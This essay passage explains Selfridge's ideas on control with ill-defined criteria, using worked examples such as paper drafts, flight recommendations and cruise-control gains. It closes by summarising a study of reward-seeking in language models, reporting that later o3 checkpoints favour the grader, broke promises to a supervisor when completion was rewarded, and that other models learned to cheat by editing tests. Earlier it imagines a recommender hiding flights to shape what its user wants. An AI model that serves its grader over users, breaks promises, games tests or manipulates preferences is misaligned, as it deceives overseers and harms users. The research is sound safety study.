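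A divides the world into "them", the system, and "us", the controllers. Control theory is supposed to provide an algorithm for "us" to control "them", and A points out that any such algorithm needs criteria for what would be best or what would be good enough. In an ill-defined situation, the criteria are often unclear and may be inconsistent with one another. A therefore separates the control of ill-defined systems, the problem in the book's title, from the problem of ill-defined criteria.

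### A paper that must be short and thorough

A's example is a technical paper, which should be short but should also give the reader enough background. Suppose an author scores some drafts out of 10 on each criterion and then takes a weighted average. (The numbers are only an illustration and do not come from the dialogue.)

| Draft | Brevity | Background | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
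|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Long | 4 | 9 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Middling | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The short draft beats the long one if brevity gets more than 6/11 of the weight (about 55%), and the long draft wins below that. The calculation doesn't determine which weights are right. A makes the same point in general terms, that we could optimise if we had a well-defined way to trade off the criteria, but we usually don't. The author might do better to ask who will read the paper, since specialists will want it short and students will want the background.

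The middling draft never gets the highest weighted score, because one of the other two scores at least 6.27 whatever the weights. But if the author only wants a paper that scores at least 5 on both criteria, the middling draft is the only one that qualifies, since the short draft fails on background and the long one fails on brevity. So the choice between finding the best draft and accepting one that is good enough can matter as much as the weights. An author who adds up weighted scores has already chosen to look for the best, perhaps without noticing.

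B responds with a "most horrifying example", a fantasy in which incredible computers control the economy, production, the weapons system and everything else. The stakes are higher than in A's example because a mistake with weapons may be impossible to correct, whereas an author who picks poor weights can revise the paper when a reviewer complains.

### Serving what a user will come to want

Selfridge returned to goals in *Adaptive Processes and Control*, the paper he wrote with Feurzeig that pointed out how little information the result of a chess game carries. The paper is undated, but its latest reference is from winter 1999, about fifteen years after the book. Selfridge and Feurzeig hold that an agent, a program that acts on somebody's behalf, should serve what its user will come to want, and that designers must state purposes precisely.

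It is hard to give an agent a purpose that is precise but still keeps up with what the user wants. People often find out what they want by seeing what they get, so an agent that sticks to its first instructions will serve them badly. But run and twiddle has to compare one result with another, and "make the user happy" is too vague to compare them by. A precise purpose can only describe what the user wants when it is written, or what somebody guesses the user will want later.

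One solution is to specify precisely how the purpose may change. For example, a program might recommend flights by adding the fare to the cost of the user's time, which it initially sets at £10 an hour. A 9-hour journey for £100 then costs £190 in total, and a 3-hour direct flight for £180 costs £210, so the program recommends the 9-hour journey. The user books the direct flight anyway, paying £80 more to save 6 hours, which suggests that an hour is worth at least £13.33 to this user. If the program raises its figure to £15, the totals become £235 and £225, and next time it will recommend the direct flight. The program always has a precise purpose, but it revises that purpose to fit the user's choices. Selfridge's 1984 hierarchy would handle the problem in the same way, with an outer loop that changes the evaluation function of an inner one.

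The agent can influence what its user comes to want. Suppose the program gets credit whenever the user accepts a recommendation. It could earn that credit by hiding the direct flights until the user forgets about them and gets used to long journeys. By its own measure, it would be serving the user's later wants perfectly. To rule this out, the designer would have to define the goal by what the user would have wanted without the program's interference, which nobody can observe. A more precise measure therefore helps, but precision can't guarantee that the measure captures what the user wants.

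### A cruise control that sets its own gain

Selfridge and Feurzeig use a car's cruise control to show what run and twiddle can add to a servo. The set point is 20 metres per second, about 45 mph, and the controller works in periods of 0.1 seconds. It smooths its readings by adding nine-tenths of the previous smoothed value to one-tenth of the latest reading. If the readings jump to a new level and stay there, the smoothed value covers 65% of the gap in one second and 99% in 4.4 seconds. Smoothing causes this delay, but it also cuts independent random errors in the readings to less than a quarter of their size.

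The servo can control the speed because someone has set the desired speed. The sign of the error then shows whether to open or close the throttle. But nobody knows the right gain beforehand, so the gain has no set point, and therefore no error that a servo could reduce.

The servo cannot use the speed error to adjust its gain as well. A simplified example, with corrections too violent for a real car, shows why. Suppose the controller removes a fixed fraction *h* of the speed error in each period, and the car starts 1 m/s too slow. If *h* is 0.5, the car is 0.5 m/s too slow after one period, then 0.25, then 0.125. If *h* is 1.5, the controller overcorrects, and the car is 0.5 m/s too fast, then 0.25 too slow, then 0.125 too fast. The errors are the same size in both cases, but the gain should go up in the first and down in the second.

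Run and twiddle can try a change and continue in the same direction while the results improve. Suppose the evaluation function is the sum of the squared errors after a disturbance of 1 m/s, so lower is better. The sum is 1/(*h*(2 − *h*)), or 1.33 when *h* is 0.5, 1.19 when it is 0.6 and 1.10 when it is 0.7. The controller keeps increasing *h* as the sum falls to 1.00 at *h* = 1, then turns back when the sum rises to 1.01 at *h* = 1.1. If it used the smoothing described above to judge each setting, it would need to wait about 4.4 seconds for the effects of the old gain to fade to 1%. That still allows about 800 trials an hour, although a stretch of rough road could make a good setting look bad.

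Although a servo can't set its own gain, an engineer who knows that too much gain makes the error alternate in sign could add a second servo that adjusts the gain to hold the overshoot at a chosen value. The outer loops of ordinary adaptive control work roughly like this. But the engineer has to know how the gain affects the car and choose a target overshoot, whereas run and twiddle needs only the evaluation function.

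That function may leave out something people care about. With *h* at 1, the controller removes the whole error in a single jerk, which the passengers may dislike. Suppose we add a penalty for discomfort, equal to *r* times the sum of the squared changes in speed. Each change is *h* times the current error, so the total cost becomes

(1 + *r* *h*²) / (*h*(2 − *h*)),

which is lowest when *r* *h*² + *h* = 1. If discomfort counts as much as speed error, so that *r* is 1, the best *h* is about 0.62. It is 0.5 if discomfort counts twice as much and 0.33 if it counts six times as much. Run and twiddle could find any of these settings once somebody has chosen *r*, but it can't choose *r*, just as the arithmetic could not choose the weights for A's paper.

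### Who sets the reference level

In the cruise control, the driver chose 20 m/s, but probably nobody asked the driver about *r*. An engineer may have set it years earlier while trying to make the car feel smooth. Shaw (2025), in *Design Obligations for Software, with Examples from Data Abstraction and Adaptive Systems*, argues that designers should face such choices openly. Shaw defines a design obligation as a responsibility that remains even when a design follows all the formal rules of its notation. The designer of a feedback system has to consider how to determine the set point, how well the tracked metric reflects the real state of the process, and, if direct measurement is impossible, what proxy might work. Shaw notes that the usual software development methods don't cover these questions.

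The speedometer measures speed quite well, but a car has no gauge for comfort, so squared changes in speed are used as a proxy. This proxy would not capture, for example, a passenger's greater dislike of braking than of acceleration.

Shaw also expects the designer to show that the system can reach its reference value, that its control actions will take it there, and that outside disturbances won't prevent this. Conflicting criteria can make the first requirement impossible to meet. A writer can ask for a paper that scores 9 on both brevity and background, but if no such paper exists, better control won't produce it, and somebody has to lower one of the targets. Shaw's obligations make the designer responsible for seeing that this happens, but they don't settle whose preferences should prevail when the people affected disagree.

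### When subgoals conflict

Selfridge and Feurzeig leave the problem of conflicting subgoals unsolved. If each subgoal has its own loop, the loops will usually settle into some compromise, but possibly one that nobody would have chosen.

Suppose the car has a second loop that tries to limit fuel use to the amount the engine burns at 16 m/s. Going up a gear, as it were, is not an option, so the speed loop pushes towards 20 and the fuel loop pushes towards 16. If each push is proportional to the loop's own gain and its distance from its target, the car settles at

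speed = (20*a* + 16*b*) / (*a* + *b*),

where *a* is the gain of the speed loop and *b* that of the fuel loop. Gains of 3 and 1 give 19 m/s, and gains of 1 and 3 give 17. The gains now act as weights, even if the engineers chose them for quite different reasons.

Letting each loop tune itself could make this worse. Suppose both gains start at 3, so the car travels at 18 m/s. If run and twiddle tunes the speed loop using only that loop's error, it will raise the loop's gain. Doubling the gain to 6 brings the car to about 18.7 m/s. This increases the fuel loop's error, but the fuel loop can undo the increase by doubling its own gain, which returns the car to 18 m/s. Neither loop has improved, and both gains are now twice as high. If they keep rising, the delays in a real car will eventually make it oscillate.

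Conflicting goals can be weighed against each other if they serve a shared higher goal, as subgoals in chess serve winning the game. Saving time and saving fuel might both reduce the total cost of a journey, if the driver can put a price on an hour. But a driver who cares about punctuality and pollution may have no way to decide how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Trials would show how much fuel each speed uses, but not how much a late arrival matters.

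Trials can still help in another way, because a driver who tries the slower journey may find that the delay doesn't bother them. The preface to the 1984 book includes improving one's understanding as part of control, and that could include understanding one's own goals. Learning about goals this way also fits the idea that an agent should serve what its user will come to want, although the agent would then be helping to form those wants, with the risk described above.

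### Serving the grader instead of the user

Selfridge and Feurzeig wanted an agent to serve its user. But an adaptive agent improves by doing well on an evaluation, so it may come to aim for a good evaluation instead. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested language models for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). This comparison does not imply that the earlier work influenced the experiment.

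The main models in the study were trained with reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader corresponds to Selfridge's evaluation function. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. High scores can't reveal whether a model is reward-seeking, because a model that serves the grader and one that serves users behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what users want.

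The researchers separated the two by changing what the models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents saying that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. They trained another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. If each copy then wrote code in the style it believed the grader liked, that was evidence of reward-seeking. The documents covered both parties because a model told only about the grader might have inferred that users wanted the same thing. Stating the preferences in the prompt would also have been unreliable, since models often suspect a test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report in the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, that they used about 4,600 documents for each party's preference.

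They applied this method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions favored the grader more strongly than the earlier ones, whether the grader's conflict in the documents was with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Choices between the other parties changed much less. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to its grader in particular, rather than to authority in general.

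In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. When the documents indicated that the grader rewarded completing tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, the late version broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% when they indicated the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So the late version could behave very honestly, but its honesty depended heavily on what the documents indicated the grader would reward.

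In one way this is what Selfridge's hierarchy requires, since an inner loop is supposed to follow its evaluation function. But when the evaluation is a poor guide to what the user wants, a loop that follows it faithfully will do the wrong thing. Even *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food. The bacterium can't tell the difference, but the late version of o3 could sometimes distinguish what the grader rewarded from what people wanted. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, the model recalled that the leadership wanted honesty, reasoned that an honest answer would fail the grader's tests, and decided to break its promise.

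The researchers checked their method on models they had trained to please a known party. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this partly to weak training and partly to the original model's existing lean towards the grader. This explanation seems plausible, but it means the method is less well tested for loyalty to users than for loyalty to graders.

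Better evidence comes from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained separately. Both had learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. In a conflict between the grader and users over list comprehensions, this training raised one model's gap in favour of the grader from 29 to 83 percentage points. The other model's gap rose only from 0 to 7 points, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had absorbed the training less deeply.

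The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and the rise was less clear on two of the four main sets of tasks. The invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend. Still, the result shows that a precise evaluation function, even one that produces good behaviour throughout training, doesn't guarantee an agent that serves its user. Correcting the agent's mistakes may not help either. Højmark and colleagues warn that further training may only teach a reward-seeking model what the grader rewards in the new cases, without making the model any less reward-seeking.
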